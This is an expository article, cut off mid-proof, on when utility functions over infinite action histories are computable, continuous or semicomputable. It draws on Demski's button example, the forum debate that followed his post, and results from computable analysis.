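# Computability and continuity constraints on utility over infinite histories

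## Infinite histories and what it means to compute a utility from one

In decision theory, a utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and a rational agent picks the action whose utility is highest on average, given its beliefs. For an agent that acts repeatedly with no fixed end, the outcome is the whole course of events, so the utility function takes an infinite sequence as its input. No computer program can read an infinite sequence to the end, and programs can compute only some of these functions. Even some simple ones are not computable, such as the function that equals 1 if an agent ever presses a certain button and 0 otherwise. The reasons come from computable analysis, the branch of mathematics that deals with computing on real numbers and other infinite objects.

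### Why whole histories, and why infinite ones

Much of the theory of repeated choice uses something simpler than a utility over whole histories. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, designers usually assign a reward to the current state of the world and add up the rewards over time. Many values do not fit this form. Order can matter, since an anaesthetic is worth much more before an operation than after it. Duration can matter too, and some values depend on whether something ever happens, such as the repayment of a debt.

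In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) review a formal result of this sort, which they published with five colleagues in 2021. In any environment with finitely many states, the deterministic rules for acting can be divided into good and bad ones in such a way that no reward that depends only on the latest state gives every good rule a higher expected total than every bad one. A designer can sometimes get round this by adding memory to the state, such as a flag that is set once the debtor pays. However, a flag of this kind can't record that something will never happen, because it only records what has already happened.

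A function on entire histories is not subject to the restriction, because it may depend on anything in them. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) makes this point for finite trajectories. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which derives a utility function from any preferences over gambles that satisfy a few consistency axioms, applies to trajectories with no extra assumption. But the utility of one trajectory then need not be related to that of its neighbours, and the best choice at any moment may depend on everything that has happened so far.

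An infinite history can represent the life of an agent that will stop at some unknown time. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, notes that an agent's lifetime is in practice always finite but usually not known in advance, since how long people are willing to run an agent often depends on how good its outputs are. Fixing a last step anyway makes the agent indifferent to everything after it. And for every horizon there is some task that needs a longer one, as Hutter (2006) had pointed out in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*; one natural way out is to let the horizon go to infinity. This idealisation matters for computability, because with a known last step there would be only finitely many possible records, and a program could store a table of their utilities, rounded to any desired precision.

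The question of computing such utilities grew out of Hutter's theory of universal AI, which centres on AIXI, an idealised, uncomputable agent that weighs up every computable environment at once. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, asked whether expected utility exists for agents with such broad beliefs. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the question to infinite sequences of perceptions, which required defining a computable function of such a sequence. The button came from separate work on agents that must trust the reasoning of their own later selves, where it is called the procrastination paradox. In April 2020, Demski used the button in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, to argue against the view that a rational agent's utility must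 be a computable function of complete descriptions of the world. Much of the later discussion starts from that post.

### Histories, prefixes and policies

An alphabet is a finite set of at least two symbols. A history is an infinite sequence of these symbols, where the first symbol records what happens at step 1, the second what happens at step 2, and so on. The button needs only two symbols, 1 if the agent presses it at that step and 0 if not. The history 0001000… has a single press, at step 4. In fuller models, each step holds an action and then a percept, whatever reaches the agent's sensors in return. With two possible actions and three possible percepts, the alphabet has six symbols.

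Theorists choose what the record contains. De Blanc lets utility depend on percepts alone, and concedes that this is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends rather than the family and friends themselves. Demski leaves out the agent's viewpoint and has each symbol state whether one basic statement about the physical world is true or false. The difference hardly matters for computability, since a program receives a sequence of symbols either way.

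The first n symbols of a history form its prefix of length n. (Leike's 2016 thesis on universal agents, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, uses "history" for the finite record so far, which is called a prefix here.) The cylinder set of a prefix is the set of all histories that begin with it. The cylinder set of 001, for example, contains 001000…, 001111… and every other continuation. There are eight binary prefixes of length three, so there are eight cylinder sets, and every binary history lies in exactly one of them. Knowing which one it lies in reveals only its first three symbols.

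Cantor space is the set of all histories over a given alphabet, with two histories counted as close if they agree for a long initial stretch. Their distance is commonly defined as 1/2ⁿ if they agree on the first n symbols and differ on the next. For example, the history 0000…, in which the agent never presses, is at distance 1/8 from 0001111…, even though the two disagree at every step from the fourth onward. The history 1000… disagrees with 0000… only once, but because that disagreement comes at the first step, their distance is 1, the greatest possible. The distance depends only on how long an observer who follows both histories from the start must wait for the first difference.

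A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take after each prefix, or gives each action a probability. An environment gives a probability to every possible next percept after each prefix and action. The product of these probabilities along a prefix is the probability that the actual history begins with that prefix, which is the probability of the prefix's cylinder set. For example, if a policy presses the button with probability 1/2 at every step, regardless of what came before, the cylinder set of 001 has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

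The agent and environment therefore work only with finite records. The probabilities of the cylinder sets still determine exactly one probability measure on the infinite histories, as *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains. This measure also assigns probabilities to events that no finite part of a history can settle, such as the agent never pressing. Under the coin-tossing policy, the probability of no press in the first n steps is 1/2ⁿ. The probability of never pressing is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n, so it is zero. The expected utility of a policy is the average of the utility function over all histories, weighted by the probability measure.

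### What a program does with an infinite input

The standard mathematical model of a program is the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Ordinary Turing machines start from a finite input. *Turing machines on represented sets, a model of computation for Analysis* (Tavana and Weihrauch, 2011) describes the usual extension, the Type-2 machine, whose input tape may hold an infinite sequence. It either halts with a finite answer or keeps writing an infinite one. Because the input tape holds the symbols themselves rather than a rule that generates them, the sequence can be one that no program could produce.

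A machine that halts has taken finitely many steps, so it has read only finitely many cells. *Approximate Axiomatization for Differentially-Defined Functions* (2025) has the same condition, allowing the machine to read any finite length of its infinite tape. No limit is fixed in advance for all inputs, and the stopping point can depend on what the machine reads. For example, a program that searches for the first 1 stops after four symbols on 0001000… and after a million on a history whose first 1 comes at step one million. On 0000… it runs forever.

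Utilities raise a second difficulty because they are real numbers. A value such as 1/3 or π has infinitely many decimal places, so no program can print them all and halt. The definition therefore requires only approximations. In Demski's form, a utility function U is computable if there is a single Turing machine that takes a history and a rational error bound ε > 0 and, for every such input, prints a rational number within ε of the true utility and halts.

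De Blanc defines U as computable if there are two computable functions, a lower bound and an upper bound, that each take a prefix of a history and return a rational number or plus or minus infinity. The utility of every history that begins with that prefix must lie between the two values. As the prefix grows along any history, both bounds must converge to that history's utility.

The two forms define the same functions. Given de Blanc's bounds, a program can compute the utility to within ε by reading the history until the bounds are at most ε apart, then printing the lower one. To get such bounds from Demski's machine, a program runs the machine on each prefix with a list of error tolerances and a limit on the number of steps, extending both as the prefix grows. Whenever the machine halts with an answer q for tolerance ε without reading past the prefix, q − ε and q + ε are bounds for every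 history that begins with that prefix. Until that happens, the bounds stay at minus and plus infinity. Demski's version is more convenient for reasoning about programs, while de Blanc's makes it easier to see how far a given prefix narrows down the utility.

### Three utility functions

Three functions on button histories serve as examples throughout. The ever-pressed utility is 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 otherwise. Demski's post uses 10 and −10 instead; the simpler values come from Vanessa Kosoy's review of the post.

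The later-is-better utility is 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses at step t, and 0 if it never presses. Waiting one more step therefore always increases the utility, as long as the agent eventually presses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use this function as a cautionary example, and Hutter's 2006 paper uses the same value as a reward, written (k − 1)/k.

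A discounted utility is a weighted sum of per-step rewards whose weights have a finite total. Leike notes that without the weights, an infinite sum of rewards may diverge. In the running example, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, which add up to 1, and the reward is 1 at each step with a press and 0 otherwise. If x₁, x₂, x₃, … are the symbols of the history, the utility is x₁/2 + x₂/4 + x₃/8 + ⋯. Each reward here depends on a single step, but Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives each whole prefix a score between 0 and 1 and discounts those scores, so order and duration can also count.

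The table gives the value of each function on four histories.

| History | Ever-pressed | Later-is-better | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000… (one press, at step 1) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0001000… (one press, at step 4) | 1 | 3/4 | 1/16 |
| 010101… (a press at every even step) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0000… (no press) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 1/3 in the third row is the sum 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ⋯. An immediate press has the same later-is-better utility as no press, but its discounted utility is higher than that of any other single press. Expected utilities differ too. The policy that tosses a fair coin at every step has an expected ever-pressed utility of 1, since it eventually presses with probability 1. Its expected discounted utility is 1/2. Its expected later-is-better utility is about 0.31, because half the time the first press comes at step 1 and gives a utility of 0.

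Suppose we know only a prefix of a history and want the tightest bounds on its utility. After 0001, the ever-pressed utility is 1 and the later-is-better utility is 3/4, whatever follows. The discounted utility lies between 1/16 and 1/8, because the remaining weights total 1/16. To compute the discounted utility to within a thousandth on any history, a program can read ten symbols, add up the weights of the steps with a press, and halt, because the remaining weights total 1/1024. If all ten symbols are zeros, the program prints 0. For the other two functions, the tightest bounds after ten zeros, or even a million, are 0 and 1.

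## Why a computable utility function must be continuous

A program that halts has read only finitely many symbols, which is enough to make every computable utility function continuous. Continuity means that, for any history and any error bound, some prefix of the history determines the utility to within that bound. In Wyeth and Hutter's formulation, the highest and lowest utilities among the prefix's continuations must both approach the utility of the full history as the prefix grows.

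### A finite reading fixes the utility

Suppose a program computes a utility function U. Given a history h and an error bound ε, it reads the first n symbols of h, for some n, then halts and prints a number q within ε of U(h). On any other history h′ that begins with the same n symbols, the program goes through the same steps and prints the same q. U(h′) is therefore also within ε of q, so U(h) and U(h′) differ by at most 2ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, a long enough prefix of h determines U(h) to any desired precision.

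Demski gives a brief version of this argument in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, with a bound of ε. Strictly, the bound is 2ε, because one utility may lie above q and the other below, but the conclusion is the same.

*Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (2016) credits Émile Borel with the theorem that every computable function on the real numbers is continuous. The theorem dates from 1912, before the Turing machine or any other formal definition of an algorithm. According to Avigad and Brattka's *Computability and analysis* (2012), Borel also noted that continuity alone is not enough to calculate a function, and that one must know its modulus of continuity, which specifies how close two inputs must be for their outputs to agree to a given precision.

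The proof limits how much the machine reads but not how well it calculates, so more computing power can't remove the need for continuity. Ziegler's *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity* makes this point with oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions no program can answer, such as whether any given program will eventually halt (the halting problem). A machine with an oracle still reads only finitely many symbols before it prints an answer, so it too can compute only continuous functions. The paper also proves a converse for functions that turn one infinite sequence into another. If such a function is continuous and defined on all sequences, some oracle makes it computable.

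### One prefix length for all histories

So far, the number of symbols the program reads may differ from history to history. When the alphabet is finite, a single length is enough for all histories. The proof uses Kőnig's lemma, which states that a tree with infinitely many nodes, each with only finitely many branches, contains an infinite path. The path starts at the root, which has infinitely many nodes beyond it but only finitely many branches, so at least one branch leads to infinitely many nodes. The path follows that branch to the next node, where the same reasoning applies, and continues without end.

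Fix ε, and call a prefix unfinished if the program reads all of it and then goes on to read another symbol. Every prefix of an unfinished prefix is also unfinished, so the unfinished prefixes form a tree. If there were infinitely many, Kőnig's lemma would give a history whose prefixes are all unfinished. The program would read that history forever, but we assumed that it halts on every history. So there are finitely many unfinished prefixes. Let H be one more than the length of the longest. The program never reads more than H symbols of any history, so any two histories that agree on their first H symbols have utilities at most 2ε apart.

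This stronger property is called uniform continuity. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) define it by such a horizon H and give a procedure that finds one. The procedure tries H = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each H, it runs the utility program on every string of length H and moves to the next H as soon as a run tries to read past the end of its string. Kőnig's lemma guarantees that the search stops.

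The lemma requires a finite alphabet. Suppose a symbol can be any positive whole number. Let k be the first symbol, and let the utility be 1 if the symbol at position k + 1 is even and 0 if it is odd. A program can compute this by reading k and then the symbol at position k + 1. But k can be arbitrarily large, so no single H works for every history.

Uniform continuity severely restricts utility functions that take only the values 0 and 1. With ε = 1/5, two histories that agree on their first H symbols have utilities at most 2/5 apart, and therefore equal. So a yes-or-no goal is computable only if there is some fixed number of steps after which every history has determined whether the goal is met. "The agent presses the button within the first million steps" satisfies this condition, but "the agent presses the button at some step" does not.

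The same fact makes it possible to search an infinite space exhaustively. Mathematics and Computation's *Seemingly impossible functional programs* (2007) presents a program by Ulrich Berger that checks, in finite time, whether a computable yes-or-no property holds for every infinite binary sequence. There are uncountably many sequences, but the property depends only on the first H symbols, so the program needs to consider at most 2ᴴ cases. Breitner adapted programs of this kind to prove that they terminate, and had to restrict them to properties with such a bound.

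### How many steps a discounted utility needs

The horizon of a discounted utility is easy to calculate. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1, the rewards after step n can add at most the sum of the remaining weights. With weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, that sum is 1/2ⁿ. It is about 0.016 after six steps and 0.008 after seven, so the first seven steps determine the utility to within 0.01.

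Reinforcement learning more often uses a discount factor γ slightly below 1, which makes each step count γ times as much as the one before. If we normalise the weights to add up to 1, step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹ and the weight remaining after n steps is γⁿ. For γ = 0.99, the remaining weight first falls below 0.01 at n = 459. Without normalisation, all utilities are 100 times larger, and the same absolute precision takes 917 steps. Yang and colleagues use the unnormalised form for reward machines, small automata that let a reward depend on earlier events. After H steps, their bound on the contribution of the unread part is rγᴴ/(1 − γ), where r is the size of the largest possible reward.

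Weights can also shrink much more slowly. If step t has weight 1/(t(t + 1)), the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, …. They still add up to 1, because each equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1), so the first n add up to 1 − 1/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows.

| Weight of step t | Weight left after n steps | Steps for precision 0.01 | Steps for precision 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2ᵗ | 1/2ⁿ | 7 | 14 |
| 0.01 × 0.99ᵗ⁻¹ | 0.99ⁿ | 459 | 917 |
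| 1/(t(t + 1)) | 1/(n + 1) | 99 | 9,999 |

A finite total is not enough to make a discounted utility computable. The program must also be able to calculate how fast the remaining weight shrinks. Ernst Specker's 1949 construction, which Avigad and Brattka describe, gives a counterexample. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, run them in parallel, and list them in the order in which they halt. If the i-th program on this list has number f(i), give step i the weight 1/2 to the power f(i). A program can calculate each weight, and the weights add up to at most 1 because no program halts twice.

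The resulting utility function is continuous, because the weights on the steps not yet read eventually total less than any error bound. The history with reward 1 at every step has a utility equal to the sum of all the weights. If a program could compute this sum to any precision, it could add up weights one by one until their total was less than 1/2ᵏ below the sum. After that, no program numbered k or lower could still halt, since it would add at least 1/2ᵏ. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Continuity is therefore not sufficient for computability, although it is necessary.

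### Where the ever-pressed utility fails

If a history contains a press, the prefix up to the first press fixes the ever-pressed utility at 1. The difficulty arises only at 0000…, the history with no press. Suppose a program computes the ever-pressed utility, and run it on 0000… with ε = 1/4. The true utility is 0, so the program must halt and print a number no greater than 1/4. By then it has read some finite number n of zeros. On any history that starts with n zeros followed by a 1, the program reads the same n zeros and prints the same number. But the utility of that history is 1, so the answer is wrong by at least 3/4. Therefore, no program computes the ever-pressed utility.

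The later-is-better utility is discontinuous at the same history. Pressing immediately after n zeros gives a utility of 1 − 1/(n + 1), which is close to 1 when n is large, while never pressing gives 0.

A single history at which an objective is discontinuous makes it uncomputable, however unlikely that history is. Yang and colleagues construct an objective that equals 0 on the sequence abaabaaab…, in which each run of a's is one longer than the last, and 1 on every other sequence. A random process with finitely many states has probability zero of producing that sequence. The objective is still uncomputable, because computability requires a correct answer on every history.

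### Why most utility functions are uncomputable

A counting argument shows that computable utility functions are the exception. A program is a finite text, so we can list all programs, shortest first. For each set S of steps, take the discounted utility that counts presses only at the steps in S. Different sets give different preferences, because if step t belongs to only one of two sets, that set's utility function assigns a higher value to a single press at step t than to no press, and the other assigns them equal value. By Cantor's diagonal argument, no list contains every set S. Given any list of sets, form a new set that contains step t exactly when the t-th set on the list does not. The new set differs from the t-th set at step t, for every t, so it is not on the list. Therefore all but countably many of these utility functions are uncomputable, even though all of them are continuous.

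Discontinuous functions are even more numerous. A continuous function's values on the countably many histories that end in endless zeros determine all its other values, so there are exactly as many continuous utility functions as real numbers. The set of all utility functions has a strictly larger cardinality.

On its own, this counting argument is a minor concern. Most of the functions it counts have no finite description, so nobody could state them as goals. Almost all real numbers are uncomputable too, and engineers do not need them. A more serious problem is that some goals are uncomputable even though they can be stated in one sentence.

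The long-run average reward, which some designers use instead of discounting, is discontinuous at every history, whereas the ever-pressed utility is discontinuous at only one. (If the average does not converge, the utility is its limit inferior, the lowest value it keeps coming close to.) Any prefix can be followed by reward 1 forever, for an average of 1, or by reward 0 forever, for an average of 0, so no prefix narrows down the possible utility.

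Another example is the wish for a society to last forever. Let each symbol be 1 if the society exists in the corresponding year and 0 if not, and let the utility be 1 for the history 1111… and 0 for all others. After any finite run of ones, the next symbol may be a 0. This utility function is discontinuous at the best history, whereas the one for the button is discontinuous at the worst, and the difference matters for approximation from one side.

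Someone may also want a certain machine to finish its calculation. If the history records at each step whether the machine has halted, this goal has the same form as the ever-pressed utility. But in this case it seems one could also get information by examining the machine's program.

Suppose, then, that the utility program receives the text of a program that generates the history, and so has a finite description of the whole infinite sequence. Demski remarks that even an agent's source code would not necessarily be enough to tell whether it ever presses the button. To prove this, take any program P and write a generator that runs P one step at a time, printing 0 for each step until P halts and 1 from then on. The history contains a press if and only if P halts, so a method that could compute the ever-pressed utility from the generator's text would solve the halting problem.

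Hoyrup and Rojas (2014) review the general result in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*. Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield proved it in the 1950s, and Ceitin proved it independently. When a machine must always answer yes or no about an infinite computable sequence, having the code of a program that generates the sequence is no more useful than being able to run the program and read its output. The code can help if the machine only has to halt when the answer is yes. Hoyrup and Rojas show that the extra information then amounts to an upper bound on the length of the shortest program for the sequence.

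Limiting the inputs to those that programs can generate weakens one conclusion, because the history obtained from Kőnig's lemma may be one that no program generates. Avigad and Brattka describe a related example by Oliver Aberth, a function on the computable real numbers whose peaks get steeper as they approach an uncomputable number. A program can calculate the function's value at any computable number, given a program for that number, but no continuous function on all the real numbers matches it at every computable number.

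### Changing the encoding

Perhaps the ever-pressed utility is uncomputable only because of how the tape records the history, as has happened with other functions. Turing originally defined computable real numbers by their decimal expansions, and *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) notes that even multiplication is uncomputable under this encoding. For example, a program multiplying 0.333… by 3 can't safely print the first digit while it has read only 3s, because the product begins 0.9 if a 2 eventually appears among them and 1.0 if a 4 does. In 1937 Turing published a correction that removes this problem with an encoding based on overlapping intervals.

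Multiplication is a continuous function, so a better encoding could rescue it. In the comments on the 2020 post, Demski challenged a reader to do the same for the button, by finding a way of describing worlds that meets three conditions:

- the ever-pressed utility is computable from the description
- every world has a description
- every possible tape describes some world.

Demski offered one attempt. Put an extra symbol at the front of the tape, 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 if not, and follow it with the usual record. The history 0001000… becomes 10001000…, and a program needs only the first symbol to find the utility. The difficulty is the tape 1000…. Its first symbol indicates that there is a press, but the rest of the tape has none, so it describes no world. (Tapes that begin with 0 and contain a 1 later on are also inconsistent, but these are easy to repair: let every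 tape that begins with 0 describe the history without a press.)

Taken literally, the challenge can be met by declaring that 1000… describes some history with a press, such as the one with a single press at step 1. All three conditions then hold, but a program can no longer read off what happens at any given step, as a reasonable encoding should allow. To find out whether the agent presses at step 1, the program must distinguish 1000… from tapes on which a 1 appears later, perhaps after a million zeros, and it cannot do that by reading only finitely many symbols.

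The fourth condition makes the challenge impossible to meet. Suppose some encoding over a finite alphabet satisfied all four. For each n, choose a tape tₙ that describes the history with a single press at step n. There are infinitely many of these tapes and only finitely many symbols, so infinitely many tapes share a first symbol. Infinitely many of those share a second symbol, and so on, as in the proof of Kőnig's lemma. This yields a tape t such that every prefix of t is a prefix of infinitely many of the tₙ.

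By the third condition, t describes some history. A program finds out what happens at step k of that history by reading a finite prefix of t. Infinitely many of the tₙ begin with the same prefix, so the program gives the same answer for all of them. At most one of them has a press at step k, so the answer must be "no press". This holds for every k, so t describes 0000…, whose utility is 0. When the utility program runs on t with ε = 1/4, it therefore reads a finite prefix and prints a number no greater than 1/4. It prints the same number for the infinitely many tₙ that begin with that prefix, but their utility is 1, so the number should be at least 3/4. Hence no such encoding exists.

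A standard result in topology shows that the argument covers every discontinuous utility function. If a program can read each step of a history off its tape, the map from tapes to histories is continuous. The space of tapes is compact, which is the property that Kőnig's lemma expresses, and a continuous map from a compact space onto the space of histories is a quotient map. A utility function that is continuous as a function of tapes is therefore also continuous as a function of histories.

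If we dropped the third condition and allowed some tapes to be invalid, the utility program would have to work only on valid tapes, and Demski's extra symbol would be enough. But this only moves the uncomputable step from the evaluation to the encoding, because a program that translated the ordinary record into the new format would have to print the ever-pressed utility first. Demski adds that people who think of a world as a collection of basic physical facts, such as the positions of particles, would probably object to a description that starts with a summary of the whole future. Even so, Demski did not regard the matter as closed.

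Another option is to change what counts as an answer. The discounted utility in the running example is positive exactly when there is a press, so the ever-pressed utility is a step function of it, equal to 0 at zero and 1 above zero. Ziegler shows that this step function, though discontinuous, becomes computable if the program receives and returns numbers only as rising approximations from below. The program can then print 0 while it sees no press and switch to 1 if one occurs. But while it is printing 0, nobody can tell whether the final value will be 0 or 1.

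### Only two worlds

In a separate exchange under the post, another reader proposed dropping the infinite history as the utility function's input instead of re-encoding it. If only the button matters, the function needs just two possible worlds, "pressed" and "not pressed", with utilities 1 and 0. A program can store both values in a table.

Demski replied that an agent has good reason to organise its model of the world around what it can perceive. An agent can observe whether someone presses the button on a given day, but it can never observe whether the button is "ever" pressed, and a model with only two worlds cannot represent the daily observations. The reader answered that the utility function's inputs need not include everything the agent has beliefs about. An agent could assign a probability close to 1 to the world "pressed" when it is pressing the button, and calculate its expected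 utility from that.

The reader's proposal avoids an uncomputable utility function. But the rule that connects the daily observations to the two worlds is the ever-pressed function itself, so the agent needs another way to assign a probability to "pressed". Demski considered this a departure from the view the post criticised, and it is close to the post's alternative of valuing events directly.

Demski also gave a richer example that two worlds can't represent. Each day is a string of symbols, from which one program can tell whether someone pressed the button and another can tell how good the day was. The agent cares most about whether the button is ever pressed, but among histories with a press, it prefers those with better days. For instance, the utility could be 2 if there is ever a press and 0 if not, plus a discounted sum of daily rewards that lies between 0 and 1. The inputs must then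 include the daily rewards as well as whether the button is ever pressed. If we add a symbol for "ever pressed" to the daily record, we get Demski's tape with the extra first symbol, including the invalid tape on which the first symbol indicates a press but none ever comes.

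## Utilities that can be approximated only from below or from above

No program can compute the ever-pressed utility, but a program can approximate it from below by printing 0 until it finds a press and 1 from then on. Programs can approximate many other uncomputable utilities from below or from above. The direction of approximation affects whether an agent with such a utility is sure to have a best policy.

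### Rising and falling estimates

A utility function is lower-semicomputable if some program, given any history, prints an endless series of estimates that never fall and converge to the true utility. Wyeth and Hutter write the estimates as a computable function φ(h, k) of the history h and a stage k. At any one stage, the program has read only finitely many symbols of the history. The true utility is at least as high as each estimate, but nobody can tell how much higher. The ever-pressed and later-is-better utilities are both lower-semicomputable. For the later-is-better utility, a program can print 0 until the first press, at step t, and 1 − 1/t after that.

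For an upper-semicomputable utility U, the estimates never rise, so each one is an upper bound on U. U is upper-semicomputable exactly when −U is lower-semicomputable. A utility that is both upper- and lower-semicomputable is computable, because the lower and upper estimates serve as the two bounds in de Blanc's definition.

A utility is limit-computable if some program prints estimates that converge to it, possibly moving both up and down, at no known rate. Every lower-semicomputable or upper-semicomputable utility is also limit-computable, but its one-sided estimates give a bound even if we stop early. For example, if the estimates only rise and the latest is 0.7, the utility is at least 0.7. If they can move both ways, an estimate of 0.7 gives no bound, and the true value could be −5.

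Lower bounds alone are of limited use for making choices. Suppose history g contains a press and history h has shown none so far. The lower bounds on their ever-pressed utilities are 1 and 0, but h's utility may still turn out to be 1. With only rising estimates, a program can confirm that g is good but never that g is better than h, because that requires an upper bound on h's utility.

### Half of continuity

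Suppose U is lower-semicomputable, and take a history h and an error bound ε. The program's estimates for h converge to U(h), so one of them eventually exceeds U(h) − ε. By then the program has read only finitely many symbols of h, say the first n. It prints the same estimate for every other history that begins with those n symbols, and the estimate is a lower bound on that history's utility too. So no history that begins with those n symbols has a utility below U(h) − ε.

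This property is lower semicontinuity. For any history h and any ε > 0, h has a prefix whose continuations all have utility at least U(h) − ε, with no limit on how far above U(h) they may be. By the same argument, every upper-semicomputable utility is upper semicontinuous, meaning that h has a prefix whose continuations all have utility at most U(h) + ε. A function is continuous exactly when it has both properties. The ever-pressed utility is lower semicontinuous at 0000… because no history has lower utility than never pressing, but it is not upper semicontinuous there because a press can follow any number of zeros.

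Under a lower semicontinuous utility, a good event can count in full however late it comes, but a bad event that comes late enough can lower utility only slightly compared with its never happening. Otherwise, no prefix could rule out a large loss. An upper semicontinuous utility reverses this, so late disasters can count in full, but a success that comes late enough can raise utility only slightly.

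A utility can be lower-semicomputable and continuous without being computable. One example is the discounted utility with Specker's weights. A program can produce rising estimates of this utility by adding up the weights of the rewarded steps as it reads the history.

Limit-computability guarantees neither lower nor upper semicontinuity at a given history. It does rule out utilities for which every prefix has one continuation with utility 0 and another with utility 1. Suppose that some program's estimates converged to such a utility on every history. We feed the program a history with utility 0 until an estimate falls below 1/4. It has read only finitely many symbols, so we can switch to a continuation with utility 1 and wait until a later estimate rises above 3/4. Then we switch back to a continuation with utility 0, and repeat this forever. The symbols the program receives form a single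 history on which its estimates keep moving between less than 1/4 and more than 3/4, so they do not converge, which contradicts the assumption.

### "Eventually", "never" and "infinitely often"

Let X be an event that an observer can recognise at the step when it happens. A prefix can confirm the goal "eventually X" but can never refute it, since X may still happen later. One occurrence of X refutes the goal "never X", but no prefix can confirm it. If achieving the goal is worth 1 and failing is worth 0, "eventually X" gives a lower-semicomputable utility and "never X" an upper-semicomputable one.

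A prefix can neither confirm nor refute "X infinitely often". For example, whatever the agent has done so far, it may press at every later step or never press again. Both utilities remain possible after every prefix, so the swinging argument applies, and no program can approximate this utility even in the limit. It takes two nested limits. For each number m, "at least m presses" is an "eventually" goal, whose utility a program can approximate from below, and the utility of "infinitely often" is the limit of these utilities as m grows.

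The table below sorts eight utilities by how a program can approximate them. One of them, Kosoy's example, gives a finite bonus for living forever. A life of T years is worth 1 − e^(−T/τ), for some constant τ, and an endless life is worth 2. Another, the sum of an "eventually" good and an "eventually" bad, adds 1 if someone ever finds a certain cure and subtracts 1 if a certain disaster ever happens.

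| Utility | Approximation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | Computable | After n symbols, the rest can add at most 1/2ⁿ |
| Ever-pressed | From below | A press confirms 1, but no prefix confirms 0 |
| Later-is-better | From below | The estimate stays at 0 until the first press, then rises to 1 − 1/t |
| Never a disaster | From above | A disaster confirms 0, but no prefix confirms 1 |
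| Finite bonus for living forever | From above | The estimate stays at 2 until death, then falls to the value of T years |
| Cure minus disaster | Only in the limit | The estimate starts at 0 and may rise once and fall once |
| Infinitely many presses | Not even in the limit | Every prefix leaves both 0 and 1 possible |
| Long-run average reward | Not even in the limit | Rewards of 0 forever give 0 after any prefix, and rewards of 1 forever give 1 |

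### Is approximation from below enough?

If computability excludes too many reasonable goals, one could require something weaker. In the comments under *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the commenter orthonormal argued that computability is too strong a condition and that enumerability is a better one. In orthonormal's example, you are about to see the source code of a running machine, and you gain 2 units of utility if it ever halts. This utility is enumerable but not computable, and orthonormal considered the problem simpler than the button.

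Alex Mennen replied that it was unclear what "enumerable" should mean for a function whose values are real numbers. One could call a function enumerable if a program can list all the rational numbers below its value. This is equivalent to lower-semicomputability, since the highest number listed so far is an estimate that rises toward the value. But Mennen doubted that orthonormal wanted this definition. If a machine can produce 2 units of utility by halting, another machine could presumably destroy 2 units by halting, and that utility can be approximated only from above. Mennen concluded that the reasoning leads to limit-computability, and added that it was not obvious we should accept such utility functions as valid.

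Mennen is right about signs, because lower-semicomputability treats gains and losses differently and nothing in the halting example justifies that. Also accepting upper-semicomputable utilities wouldn't be enough, because an agent that hopes one machine halts and fears that another will has a utility in neither class. Limit-computability covers all these cases, but an estimate then no longer guarantees anything about the true utility.

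Orthonormal answered that the intended condition was stronger than limit-computability and was modelled on logical inductors. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against it at bounded risk. Given any machine, a logical inductor could produce a series of predictions of the utility of its output. The predictions eventually reach the correct value if the machine halts and still converge if it doesn't, and machines that provably have the same output get the same limit.

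However, the estimates may converge to a different utility function from the one in the example. Suppose a machine never halts, but the inductor's axioms are too weak to prove this. The inductor's probability that the machine halts then stays above some positive number forever, and so does its estimate of the utility, although the true utility is 0.

Mennen then distinguished two functions, one from machines to outcomes and another from outcomes to utilities. A generalisation of Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide non-trivial questions about what other programs do, implies that at least one of these functions is uncomputable. Orthonormal wanted the utilities to be computable and the outcomes hard to predict, as in Go, where it is easy to tell who has won a finished game but hard to find a winning move. Mennen wanted the outcomes to be computable, with "never halts" treated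 as a limit of partial information rather than as an outcome in its own right.

Mennen's version uses an infinite history, which shows what the machine does one step at a time, so the utility is the uncomputable part. Orthonormal's version treats "does not halt" as a single finished outcome, much like the proposal to use only the two worlds "pressed" and "not pressed". Both versions keep an uncomputable step, and the two commenters did not reach agreement.

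### When a best policy exists

In the same comments, Kosoy also objected to goals like the button because a discontinuous utility function may have no optimal policy. The existence of an optimal policy requires only one of the two halves of continuity.

Suppose first that the agent controls every symbol of the history, so choosing a policy means choosing a history. Let U be upper semicontinuous, and let S be the supremum of its values, the smallest number that no utility exceeds (or infinity if no such number exists). The histories divide into finitely many groups by their first symbol, so at least one group also has supremum S. Fix the first symbol of such a group. The same reasoning within the group gives a second symbol, then a third, and so on. This produces a history h such that, for every prefix of h, the utilities of the histories beginning with that prefix have supremum S.

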